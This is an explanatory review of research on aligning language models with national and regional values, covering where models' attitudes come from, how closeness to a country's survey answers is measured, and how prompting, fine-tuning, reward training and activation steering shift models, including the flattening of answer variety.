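# Aligning language models with national and regional values, and the justifications for doing so

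## What does it mean to align a language model with a country's values?

Cultural alignment means making a language model's answers and behaviour match the values and norms of a particular culture, in practice usually a country's. Researchers try to do this by adding an instruction to the prompt or by training the model further on chosen examples. Some governments pay for national models, which developers build or adapt for one country. Companies more often practise localisation, adjusting one global product to each country's language, law and norms. All this work starts from the observation that a model already leans some way on moral and political questions before anyone adapts it. This lean comes from how developers make the model.

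### Where a model's attitudes come from

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting what is likely to come next from the words so far. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers make one in stages. In pre-training, they run an enormous body of text through a network of adjustable connections, and an algorithm changes the strength of those connections whenever the network makes a mistake. After weeks or months, this produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given, whether a sermon or a manifesto. In post-training, developers teach the base model to answer questions by giving it example answers to imitate (supervised fine-tuning), and then typically by rewarding answers that human judges like and penalising those they dislike.

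A finished language model's answers about abortion or what children owe their parents will usually lean one way, even if nobody ever wrote down a position for it. The model's default attitude is the way its answers lean when nobody has named a country.

Much of what a model values seems to come from post-training. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) summarises research by Rozado, who found that most conversational models leaned left on standard political tests while their base models stayed comparatively neutral. In the experiments in *Value Drifts* (2025), the fine-tuning examples set a model's values, and later training on human preferences barely changed them, because the preferred and rejected answers in commonly used data express nearly the same values. When the researchers built data in which those answers expressed widely different values,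 preference training could override the values set by fine-tuning.

Training can also amplify an imbalance in the examples. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took survey questions on which two American groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers. They built eleven training sets, in which one group's share of the answers ranged from none to all, and trained three base models on them using five methods. On questions the examples covered, all five methods produced models that favoured the larger group by more than its share of the examples. On other questions, the models still moved toward the larger group, but by less. Letting the models reason before answering removed most of the exaggeration, but they still favoured the larger group in proportion to its share of the examples. A developer can therefore release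 a markedly slanted model without meaning to, because the people who wrote the examples mostly agreed with each other.

### Values, norms and cultures

*Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP* (Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen, 2024), a survey of 127 publications on language technology, offers working definitions of values, norms and culture. Values are beliefs about desirable ends or ways of behaving, which people rank by importance and use to judge things. Norms are the rules that govern how people in a group behave. A culture is the set of shared ideas, language and social practices that develop as people in a society interact. For example, a woman who puts family loyalty above her career holds a value, while her town's expectation that grown children visit on Sundays is a norm.

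Most researchers distinguish cultures by national borders or standard languages, in good part because the large surveys report their results by country. The definition of culture itself does not mention a state.

### The finding that set the field going

Several earlier papers had reported that models sounded Western, but later work most often responds to *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in September 2024). The study tested five models that OpenAI released between May 2020 and May 2024, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. Each model answered ten questions from the World Values Survey, a repeated international survey of moral, social and political attitudes, and its European counterpart. The instruction told the model to answer as an average human being and gave no nationality. The researchers averaged each model's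 answers across ten wordings of that instruction ("typical person", "world citizen" and so on), except for GPT-3, which OpenAI withdrew before they could do this.

They then placed each model on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which gives every country a position on two scales. One runs from traditional to secular values and reflects attitudes to religion, authority and family. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress tolerance, gender equality and taking part in public life.

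All five models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was nearest to Finland, at a distance of 0.20 on the map, and farthest from Jordan, at 4.10. Telling GPT-4o to answer as someone born and living in a given country cut its average distance from 2.42 to 1.57, and its distance to Jordan from 4.10 to 0.36. But it made some matches worse. For example, the distance to Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43.

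Tao and colleagues could not establish the cause. They list the English prompts, the mix of pre-training texts and the American developers as possible causes, and they suspect that biased human feedback pushed GPT-3.5-turbo toward secular values. They also warn that a model's survey answers may not predict how it behaves in ordinary conversation.

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) found the Western lean again in a wider range of models. It tested twelve models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers, and all ten that could be placed on the map, including Chinese models, fell on the self-expression side. But changing only the tone of the instruction moved one model by 2.4 map units, as far as some countries are from each other, so a claim such as "closest to Finland" needs a wide margin of error.

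Whether a model reflects the values of the country that built it is less clear. Czolgowski and Iyasele compared an American, a Polish and a Chinese model with survey answers from the three countries and found that none matched its home population best. The Chinese model's worst match was with China. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues, 2026) reports instead that two American and two Chinese models differed in much the same way as American and Chinese people do. But that comparison included only the statements on which the American and Chinese models had disagreed, which is bound to make any difference look larger.

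### Five things that "local" can mean

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) says that AI has to be "locally relevant", meaning that it should speak local languages with local accents, respect local laws and reflect cultural norms and values. These tasks are very different, and the list needs to be split further.

The simplest meaning is linguistic, so that somebody who writes in Danish gets good Danish back. But fluency in a language does not give a model the attitudes of its speakers. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale base their study, *Multilingual != Multicultural*, on that distinction, and Tao and colleagues cite evidence from 14 countries and languages that asking a question in the local language does not reliably yield answers that match local surveys.

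Local knowledge consists of facts. Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen give the example that tofu pudding is typically sweet in southern China and salty in the north. Manners include whether a guest takes off her shoes or brings the host a present. *CultureScope* (2025), a test of cultural understanding, lists both customs.

Law is different again because a state can enforce it. Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* reported that OpenAI would continue to offer its global ChatGPT in the United Arab Emirates, adapt it to local law where that law prohibits certain content, and tell users when a restriction applies. It gave the example of a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, where a user who asks about gay rights might be told that the request breaks the law.

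That leaves contested moral and political values, such as views on whether homosexuality and abortion can be justified and whether more respect for authority would be a good thing. All three are among the ten questions that Tao and colleagues used.

The dispute about national alignment is about these contested values. Someone can check the other four kinds of adaptation by consulting a native speaker, a cook, a host or a statute book. People do object to laws that restrict speech, but reporting a ban does not imply that it is just or unjust. Citizens of the same country disagree about abortion or authority, and the law does not settle who is right. Those whose values differ from the majority's or the government's are a dissenting minority, whether or not they belong to a separate ethnic or religious group. They speak the same language as their neighbours and know the same food.

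These categories overlap a little. The *CultureScope* list of manners includes alcohol, pork and how men greet women, which some people see as matters of custom and others as moral rules. OpenAI says localisation may affect language or tone but promises it will never affect "the substance or balance of facts presented". That promise covers facts, so it is less clear what it rules out when a user asks for a moral judgement.

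### Describing a value and voicing it

If a user asks what most Jordanians think about abortion, a model can answer with survey figures that anyone can check. But if the user asks whether abortion is justifiable, a direct answer either way expresses a value as the model's own. Philosophers make the same distinction between descriptive and normative morality, and Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen observe that research on language technology often overlooks it. Role-play falls somewhere between the two, because a user who tells a model to answer as a person from Thailand knows that the answer is meant to represent a Thai person's views.

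Current models describe countries fairly well. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) compared survey results from 40 countries with the answers of four recent models: Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.6-Plus, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers asked each model to describe a population by estimating what share of it would choose each answer to a survey question. When they named no country, the models' answers lay 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's surveyed position. Naming the country reduced the average error to between 0.15 and 0.24 units. For comparison, the average country on their version of the map lies 0.40 units from the centre.

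A model that can describe a group's values accurately may still fail to reflect them in its answers. Czolgowski and Iyasele point to research in which models that could accurately state a group's spread of opinion often failed to reproduce that spread when they answered as individual members. Negru and colleagues cite a test across 36 country-language pairs in which models could tell opposing values apart but did not apply them consistently when giving advice, even when explicitly told to take on a nationality. For related reasons, *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (2026) separates the evaluation of what a model knows about a culture from that of what it does.

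Values can also affect an answer when the user hasn't asked for them. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* describes an experiment that gave models the same information about a friend's state of mind in English and in Chinese. In English, the models judged the depression more severe and were more likely to recommend a therapist. A user worried about a friend would have no sign that the language of the question had shaped the advice.

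The difference matters to dissenters. A model that describes a country's values can report that a third of the country disagrees, but a model that gives one national answer as its own leaves those people out.

### One request, three justifications

Suppose a woman tells a language model that her father is eighty-two and can no longer live alone, and asks what she ought to do. Views on this differ widely between countries. The Institute for Family Studies' *Commitment to Family in Increasingly Post-Christian Europe* reports from European and World Values Survey data that 93% of adults in Georgia agree that adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents, compared with 16% in the Netherlands. IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023), a catalogue entry for the 2018 round, reports that 98% of some 3,000 people sampled in China agreed that caring for an ill parent is a child's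 duty.

Conviction may not explain the whole gap. The sociologist Christian Smith told the Institute that religious tradition and a general attachment to family matter, but so does the strength of the welfare state, because public care reduces what parents need from their children. A model could therefore give a Georgian daughter and a Dutch daughter different advice just because it knows which services exist near each of them. The contested question is whether the model should treat taking her father in as something she owes him. A model adapted to Georgia might start from that duty and help her meet it, while one adapted to the Netherlands might set out the options for professional care and tell her the choice is hers.

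Cultural relativism is the claim that the norms of a person's culture determine what is right for that person. On this view, the Georgian daughter has the duty and the Dutch daughter does not, so both answers are correct.

Self-determination is the right of a people to decide its own political status and run its own affairs, which on this argument include the systems that advise its members. Georgians may choose a model that treats caring for parents as a family duty, and the Dutch may choose one that does not. A foreign company has no standing to overrule either choice, regardless of who is right about what children owe their parents.

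Market segmentation means dividing customers into groups and selling each a version that suits its demand. A company gives the two daughters different answers because Georgian and Dutch customers want different products, just as it might sell each group different phone plans.

People who argue for national alignment rarely keep these ideas apart. Gardels, in *The Babelian Tower Of AI Alignment*, holds that no single conception of the good life suits "all times, all places and all peoples", which sounds like relativism. But much of the essay supports moral diversity, the factual claim that moral beliefs differ between groups, which doesn't establish who is right. Gardels also quotes Arthur Mensch of the French AI company Mistral, who objects that American models are "shaping our cultural understanding of the world" and that Europe cannot accept a "strategic dependency". This is an argument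 from self-rule, and Mensch has a commercial interest in it because Mistral sells its own models. OpenAI reports that governments want sovereign AI, meaning control over the AI they depend on, and that they want to "build with us".

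## How is a model's closeness to a country's values measured?

Anyone adapting a language model to Georgia needs to know how far its answers are from Georgian opinion initially, and whether adaptation brings them closer. Researchers usually measure this by giving the model survey questions that people in many countries have already answered, then scoring how closely the answers match. The method is inexpensive and covers about a hundred countries. But there are several ways to compute the score, and a model can match a country perfectly on one and not at all on another.

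### From a survey question to a score

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, introduced a procedure that many later studies use. It draws on 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 353 from the World Values Survey and the rest from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys. One asks whether employers should put people of their own country ahead of immigrants when jobs are scarce, with answers from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly".

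For each question, researchers compute the national answer distribution, which is the share of a country's respondents who chose each option. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of Asian public opinion, also weights respondents by demographic group so that the sample better represents the population.

Researchers also need a distribution of answers from the model. A model assigns each option a probability before it gives an answer, and Durmus and colleagues recorded those probabilities. Researchers who cannot see them can ask the question many times and count the answers. Rystrøm and colleagues instead told models to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic, and counted how many of the invented respondents were in favour.

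The usual way to compare the two distributions is the Jensen-Shannon distance. Call the model's distribution P and the country's Q, and let M be the average of the two. Then:

JSD(P, Q) = √( ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M) )

KL(P‖M) = Σᵢ Pᵢ · log₂(Pᵢ / Mᵢ)

The sum runs over the answer options, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how poorly M stands in for P. The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. Durmus and colleagues subtract it from 1 to get a similarity, and average that over all n questions:

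similarity(model, country) = (1/n) Σ [ 1 − JSD(P, Q) ]

The whole distribution of answers matters because very different distributions can have the same mean. Suppose a survey asks whether divorce can be justified, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). In one country, half the people answer 1 and half answer 10. In another, half answer 5 and half answer 6. The mean is 5.5 in both. A model that answers 5 half the time and 6 half the time also averages 5.5, so comparing means would show a perfect fit with both countries. But its Jensen-Shannon similarity is 1 with the moderate country and 0 with the divided one, where nobody gives either of the model's answers.

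However, the Jensen-Shannon distance ignores the order of the answers. A model that always answers 5 has a similarity of 0 both to a country where everybody answers 6 and to one where everybody answers 10. *Mind the Gap* therefore also uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far answers would have to move along the scale, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. As a fraction of the scale, the model's distance is 0.11 to the first country and 0.56 to the second.

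Averaging over many questions can hide a large error on one of them. In a survey, about 31% of Russians said that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, while 42% gave the most common answer, that it is acceptable. When Durmus and colleagues asked their model how someone from Russia would respond, it assigned 73.9% to "unacceptable" and 0.5% to "acceptable". Yet over the whole set of questions, the same instruction made the model's answers more similar to Russia's than to any other country's.

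### Distance on a map, and Hofstede's scales

The other main measure is distance on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which Tao and colleagues used to place GPT-4o 0.20 units from Finland. Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026), in *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, write the calculation out in full. They code a model's answers to the ten questions as numbers. From each number they subtract the survey's mean for that question, and they divide by its standard deviation, so that a four-point question counts as much as a ten-point one. They then multiply the results by weights from a principal component analysis of the human answers, a statistical method that finds the combinations of questions on which people differ most. That gives two numbers, PC1 and PC2, which they rescale to fit the published map:

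x = 1.81 · PC1 + 0.38

y = 1.61 · PC2 − 0.01

The score is the straight-line distance between the model's point and the country's point:

d = √( (x_model − x_country)² + (y_model − y_country)² )

A country's point on the map is an average over its people, so a moderate country and a divided one can appear at the same place. The map also reduces ten answers to two coordinates, so a model can share a country's point while disagreeing with it on individual questions, if the differences cancel out.

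Some researchers use a third measure, the six dimensions of the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede: power distance (how far people accept unequal power), individualism, uncertainty avoidance, drive for achievement, long-term orientation and indulgence. Researchers can give a model Hofstede's standard 24-question survey and use fixed formulas to turn its answers into six scores. Rystrøm and colleagues object that Hofstede calibrated those formulas on people, and that a model's answers may not be related to one another as people's are.

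All these measures can give a good score to a model that has not adapted at all. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), the models' answers for every country bunched near the middle of the scale, so a model would score well by accident on any country whose real values are also there. The researchers therefore combine a model's distance from the true value with how far its answers depart from the global average.

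### What recent comparisons report

In the most informative recent test, *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (July 2026), Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues put 101 World Values Survey questions to four models in seven languages, covering thirteen countries. They asked each question in four ways: in the local language without naming a country, with the user mentioning her country, with an instruction to answer as if from that country, and with a request to predict how someone from there would answer.

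Each answer's score is its distance from the national answer distribution, from 0 to 1, mostly using the Wasserstein measure. The table shows how much closer each approach brought the model to that distribution than the plain English question did. A negative number means the model moved away.

| Model | Local language only | User names her country | Model answers as a local | Model predicts a local's answer |
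|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Prediction, the approach that most clearly asks a model to describe a country's values rather than voice them, worked best for three of the four models. The approach closest to ordinary use, in which a user mentions in passing where she is from, had very little effect on most models.

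Even the best gains are modest. GPT-5.4's distance fell by about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. But some of the remaining distance was unavoidable, because the researchers compared a single answer with a whole population's answers. In the divided country of the earlier example, any single answer scores 0.5, whether it is 1, 5 or 10. On questions with ordered answers, the median respondent's answer scores best. A model that does well on this test therefore gives answers from the middle of the country's range of opinion, and having more people at either end changes the best answer only if it moves the median.

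The gains were largest on religion and smallest on trust in institutions. GPT-5.4 predicted much more trust among Indians than they reported, and it did not predict the high trust that Chinese respondents reported. Jordan was the best case for three of the models, while Britain, Canada and the United States were weak for all four. Wedgwood and colleagues conclude that models reproduce large, familiar contrasts better than subtle ones. Gemini's score leaves out the fifth of questions to which it gave no usable answer, and many of its refusals came in Arabic.

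They ran the same test on three models built for particular languages. Jais, an Arabic model, moved away from Arab respondents when it predicted their answers (−0.022), while the four general models moved closer (0.036 to 0.121). Jais has only 8 billion parameters (adjustable connections), so its size may explain this better than its origin.

Rystrøm and colleagues examined the effect of language alone more closely. They tested three of Google's Gemma models and three of OpenAI's in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese, and correlated the share of invented respondents in favour of each topic with the real share. The best correlations were about 0.4. Most correlations between the countries themselves were between 0.7 and 0.95, although the researchers used a slightly different formula for these. Five of the six models were closer to American opinion than to Dutch opinion when tested in Dutch,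 but none was closer to American opinion than to that of Portugal and Brazil when tested in Portuguese. Better language skills were associated with better alignment across the Gemma models, but only in English for OpenAI's models. The strongest predictor of alignment was self-consistency, meaning how similarly a model answered when asked about the same topic again, so some of what looks like poor cultural fit may be noise.

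Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, covered far more countries with one older model, GPT-4o-mini. They asked it to rate how justifiable thirteen acts are, including tax cheating and euthanasia, using the languages in which each country had been surveyed, and averaged ten runs. The model's answers matched people's best in English-speaking and Western European countries, and differed less between Western and non-Western countries than people's answers do. It rated bribery and fare-dodging as almost never justifiable in every language. Its ratings of political violence varied more between countries than people's do.

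The model's ratings of abortion, homosexuality and divorce clustered in the range typical of the West. The paper is inconsistent about whether this makes the model stricter or more permissive than people elsewhere, so the clustering is more reliable than either account of its direction. The method also assigns identical model answers to countries that conducted their surveys entirely in the same language, such as Argentina and Mexico in Spanish, and Iraq and Tunisia in Arabic.

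Negru and colleagues compared American and Chinese models on Hofstede's scales, but replaced his survey with 281 statements from Kialo, an online debating site. For example, agreeing that unpaid internships should be banned counts toward low power distance. The American models tended to agree with that statement, while the Chinese ones did not. Across all the statements, however, only Qwen followed the Chinese national profile. DeepSeek was about as low on power distance as the American models and had the highest indulgence score of the four models.

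The same four models also assigned the points for each statement, so the measure is not independent of what it measures. Human annotators checked a sample of 56 statements. On three of the six scales, they differed from one another by more than a point on average, while the models' average scores differed by less than that. Averaging over sixty or more statements per scale evens out some of this disagreement, but small differences between models mean little.

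### How much depends on the wording

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) is the most direct criticism of these measures. The researchers tested five models, now superseded, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 opinion questions. When they reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number, the models often gave different answers. The shift was often larger than the standard deviation between countries in the same data, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

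They found similar instability in a task closer to real use. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters to express opposite ends of each Hofstede dimension, such as individualism and collectivism, and the models rated 600 pairs. Asking a model to explain its reasoning before rating, or telling it that it was a career coach rather than a hiring manager, shifted its preferences considerably on some dimensions.

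Instructing the models to take on a nationality did not fix the measure. With a standard prompt, the gap between the models' answers and people's answers was about six times the gap between people in different countries. A prompt optimised for the task by software cut this to about twice. On this evidence, Indonesians' answers would be a better guide to Jordanian opinion than those of a model told to answer as a Jordanian.

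Khan and colleagues also showed that a single design choice can produce a striking result. Researchers had earlier forced GPT-4o to choose between saving people from different countries, and reported that it values human lives differently depending on nationality. When Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison with a "no preference" option, GPT-4o chose that option every time. A forced choice may still expose a slight lean, but few readers of the original claim would have guessed that the model would express no preference if allowed.

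Nguyen and Ahmad quantified the noise in the map measure. For each model and question, they added the variation between repeated runs to the variation between wordings, and divided the total by the spread between different models' average answers. When the ratio exceeds 1, the noise is larger than the differences that researchers want to interpret. That happened for 49 of 117 pairs of model and question, and for GPT-4o on six of the ten questions. The test is strict because the divisor is the spread between models rather than between countries, so even a little noise can push the ratio above 1 when models mostly agree on a question.

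Some models refused to answer questions on the contested values that national alignment is about. Llama 3.1 8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion under every wording, so it has no position on the map.

Khan and colleagues write that their findings should not be taken to show that such evaluations are "fundamentally invalid", and they recommend that researchers register their designs in advance and try to break their own results. Khan and colleagues compared the effect of reordering options with differences between countries, but did not measure how much the same reordering changes people's answers, which also depend on how a survey presents its questions. Human survey data also did poorly in one of their tests, which grouped 65 countries using only one or two of Hofstede's six dimensions. The groups resembled those from all six hardly more than chance would produce, for both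 people's answers and the models'.

Models' lean toward Western values has persisted across changes of wording, model and method. A small gain from one prompt over another, however, means little unless it holds across many wordings.

### What a survey answer can stand for

Survey answers may also not be comparable across countries. Rystrøm and colleagues cite the political scientists Alemán and Woods, who asked in 2016 how comparable value orientations from the World Values Survey are across countries. When a survey asks whether more respect for authority would be good, one population may think of parents and another of the police. If so, the same answer expresses different values, and a single set of weights cannot put both countries on one map. This matters most for claims that a model is closer to Finland than to Jordan. It matters less when researchers ask whether a model moved closer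 to Jordan after training, because Jordan's answers stay fixed as the target. Even then, the model has to understand the questions as Jordanians do, and Tao and colleagues asked theirs in English.

Models may also have been trained on the survey results. The World Values Survey publishes its data, so a model that predicts Egyptian opinion accurately might be reproducing published figures. This is a problem when researchers treat the score as evidence that a model understands a culture and will get unsurveyed questions right, but not for a user who only wants to know what Egyptians think. The models' errors are evidence against wholesale recall, since a model reproducing the published figures would not have missed Chinese trust in institutions or put Russian disapproval of sex outside marriage at more than twice its real level. But partial recall could still inflate the scores. A cleaner test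 would use survey rounds published after a model's training data ends.

Finally, a model's survey answers may not predict what it does in conversation. People's stated preferences can also differ from what they do, and Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, cites research on this gap going back to the 1930s. Tao and colleagues note, however, that people's answers to the World Values Survey correlate with some of their real behaviour.

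In one example, Durmus and colleagues asked their model, in English, how someone from Turkey would answer a question about whether the government should be able to stop people from publicly calling for violent protests. The model answered that most Turks would want the government to have that power, and 57% of Turkish respondents had said the same. When the researchers asked the question in Turkish and named no country, the model gave the opposite answer and defended free expression as a basic human right. Scoring the English answer would place the model close to Turkey on this question, but a user writing in Turkish would get the other answer.

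## How are models moved toward a country's values, and what is lost?

A developer who wants a model to answer more like Jordanians can name Jordan in the prompt, train the model further on Jordanian survey answers, reward it for answers that fit Jordanian norms, or alter its internal calculations while it answers. Researchers have raised survey scores with all four methods. But training in particular tends to make a model's answers less varied than those of the country's own people, which researchers call flattening.

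### Naming the country in the prompt

Telling a model to answer as a person born and living in India doesn't change the model itself, which relies on what it learned about India in training. In *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Leng and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of such prompts on Llama 3, an open model from Meta, across 18 countries. On their scale of 0 to 100, a model scores 100 if it chooses each country's most common answer to every World Values Survey question. Llama 3 averaged 62.29 without a country in the prompt and 66.22 with one.

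Czolgowski and Iyasele note that naming the country, as Tao and colleagues did, improved the match for 71–81% of countries in later GPT models, but not for the rest. Small models respond less reliably. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) gave three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters a one-line instruction for each of Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam. The instruction reliably moved the model closer to the country's place on the Inglehart–Welzel map in only one of the twelve combinations of model and country, and it moved Llama further from India and Mexico.

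A longer instruction describing a named person with the country's average survey answers usually worked better, though not for Llama. The researchers probably read the happiness scale backwards when writing these profiles, which describe Mateo from Mexico as "not at all happy" and Soren from Denmark as "not very happy", although people in both countries report high happiness in surveys.

### Training on survey answers

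Cultural versions of fine-tuning differ mainly in where the example answers come from.

CultureLLM starts with World Values Survey questions and a country's answers to them, uses a language model to reword them into many variants, and trains on the result. *CultureRL* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this method as a baseline, with 500 examples from each of nine countries and a Qwen model of 3 billion parameters. The training raised average similarity to the national answer distributions from 72.5 out of 100 to 79.5 when one model learned from all nine countries, but only to 75.9 when each country had its own model.

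CultureSPA, a method by Xu and colleagues, uses no new data from the countries it targets. They had Llama 3 write about 13,000 new survey questions and answer each one 19 times, once as itself and once as a person from each of the 18 countries. They then trained the model only on the answers that changed when the prompt named a country. Training raised the score only from 66.22, with prompting alone, to 68.01. Because the training examples come entirely from what the model already associates with each country, they can reinforce stereotypes as easily as real knowledge.

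Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026) collected new data on Sri Lanka for *LKValues*. They surveyed 205 volunteers online in Sinhala, Tamil and English about 51 candidate values. They kept the 40 that more than half endorsed, including hospitality, patriotism and non-violence. GPT-5-Mini then picked out about 47,000 Sri Lankan news reports that touched on one of these values and turned them into about 150,000 short scenarios, each with an explanation of how it supports the value. Google Translate produced the Sinhala versions.

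Training on this material and some general Sinhala text raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-4B from 0.610 to 0.863 on a test of 1,000 value judgements. Part of the gain came from better formatting, since 18% of the model's outputs before training were not valid answers. Similar training lowered the accuracy of Aya-Expanse-8B from 0.734 to 0.569. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 0.953 without this training, so the test probably measures general competence and widely shared moral judgement more than anything specifically Sri Lankan.

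The majority rule determines in advance whose values the model learns. Muthugala and colleagues acknowledge that it can leave out values that are important but divide the country. With 205 respondents, sampling error alone is about five points either way at the 85% confidence level they chose, so a value with 52% support in the survey may not have a majority in Sri Lanka. Tamil speakers took part in the survey, but the training data and the test are only in Sinhala and English.

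The content of the examples seems to matter more than their language. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite Jinnai's finding that a model trained on English text with Japanese moral norms did better than one trained on Japanese text with Western norms.

One experiment shows that training can move errors from one group to another. Researchers found the five demographic groups whose answers about the importance of God the Polish model Bielik matched worst, and trained it on fewer than 1,200 of those groups' answers to other questions. The error fell by 16.8%, and the model matched all five groups better. But elderly Chinese people replaced elderly Americans as the worst-matched groups.

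### Rewarding answers that fit national norms

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers instead of example answers to copy. Zhao and colleagues first built a pool of norms from 62 World Values Survey questions whose most common answers differ between countries. They sorted the questions into eight themes and turned each country's most common answer into a sentence. For Iraq, one sentence is that adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents.

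During training, software finds the theme closest to each question and retrieves the target country's norms on it. The model writes several answers, and GPT-4o-mini scores each one. An answer gets +1 if it supports at least one of the norms, −1 if it contradicts any of them, and 0 if it is evasive or unrelated. The algorithm then makes the answers that scored above the average for that question more likely. GPT-4o-mini's scores matched the researchers' on 81% of 101 hand-labelled examples.

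The Qwen model's average similarity rose from 72.5 to 82.8, compared with 79.5 for fine-tuning. The norms and the test both come from the World Values Survey, so some of the gain may come from learning the test's answers. On Hofstede's scales, a more independent check, the average distance from the nine countries' published scores fell from 246 to 118, compared with 135 for fine-tuning.

One of their test questions resembles the case of the eighty-two-year-old father. A user asks whether people who have cut off their family should still pay for a care home or a funeral. The model fine-tuned for Iraq called the question complex and listed considerations. The model trained by reward answered that paying would be responsible, because family is very important in Iraqi culture. The scoring rule explains the difference. An evasive answer earns nothing, and an answer that contradicts even one norm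 loses a point, however many others it supports. An answer that fairly presents the views of Iraqis who reject the duty therefore risks the lowest score.

### Steering the model's internal calculations

A model processes text in layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. Activation steering changes those numbers while the model is answering, without changing its weights.

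Dang and colleagues assembled 600 everyday dilemmas with two options each, such as whether to support a company that wants to replace religious holidays with elective ones. For half of the dilemmas, they ran the model on the situation paired with the secular option, then on the same situation paired with the traditional option, and recorded the activations. The average difference between the two, v, gives a direction from traditional to secular. They found a direction from survival to self-expression values in the same way. To steer the model, they add the direction to the activations h at four layers:

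h′ = h + αv

α sets the strength of the push. The researchers chose a value for each country that brought the model as close as possible to the country's place on the map, then measured the result on the other half of the dilemmas.

Qwen3-4B started 3.59 units from India. Naming India reduced the distance to 3.48, the detailed profile to 2.40, and the profile combined with steering to 0.63. But the dilemmas are an imperfect substitute for the survey. When 65 Vietnamese people answered both, their survey answers predicted their choices in the dilemmas on only six of the ten topics.

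Steering is also imprecise. With steering alone, a push along one scale moved the models 72–81% as far along the other. Countries' real positions on the two scales are correlated (0.47), so the models may have learned a real pattern. But a developer who wants a more religious model will also get one that gives more weight to security and less to self-expression. Steering also lowered accuracy on a standard test of general knowledge, in the worst case from 0.608 to 0.530 for Gemma. And because the target is a country's average position, steering doesn't reflect how much its people disagree.

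### Closer to the country, with fewer different answers

Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, measured how fine-tuning affects the variety of a model's answers. They tested six open models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families on 31 World Values Survey questions about subjects such as trust, religion and democracy, using respondents from 14 countries, including Nigeria and New Zealand. Each prompt, written in English, described a real respondent by country, region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status, and the model had to answer as that person. The researchers trained each model on the answers of 20 people per country and tested it on 80 others.

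The alignment score compares the model's answer with the real person's. A matching answer gets full marks, and a near miss on an ordered scale gets partial marks. The diversity score uses the same comparison to measure how much the model's answers differ for people from different countries. Real people from different countries score 37.9 on diversity.

Alignment rose in every model, by 1.7 to 11.9 points. The table shows how variety changed when the models were trained on all 14 countries.

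| Model | Diversity score | Answers that match people's most common one | Different answers per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.5 → 5.7 | 41% → 48% | 2.5 → 1.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.6 → 10.0 | 41% → 58% | 2.1 → 1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 → 3.9 | 42% → 57% | 2.3 → 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 → 5.1 | 41% → 56% | 2.7 → 1.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.3 → 10.0 | 39% → 52% | 2.4 → 1.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.9 → 5.7 | 40% → 55% | 2.6 → 1.2 |
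| People | 37.9 | 50% | 3.6 |

The models were already less varied than people before training, and afterwards they gave little more than one answer to each question. Five of the six chose the most common answer more often than people do. Because the diversity score compares different countries, a score near 5 means a model gave Jordanians and New Zealanders almost the same answers, even though its training data should have helped it tell them apart. Diversity again stayed below 11 in versions of each model trained without the American and Australian answers.

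Trained models often settle on the most common answer, but not always. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 54% of people said "somewhat", 27% "not very much" and 15% not at all. Nearly all the trained models chose "not very much" every time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that they did so because this middle option is close to the answers on either side. But on the paper's own alignment score, always answering "somewhat" would have scored about 0.80, compared with about 0.74 for "not very much". On attendance at religious services, one version of Qwen3 settled on an answer that only 6% of people gave.

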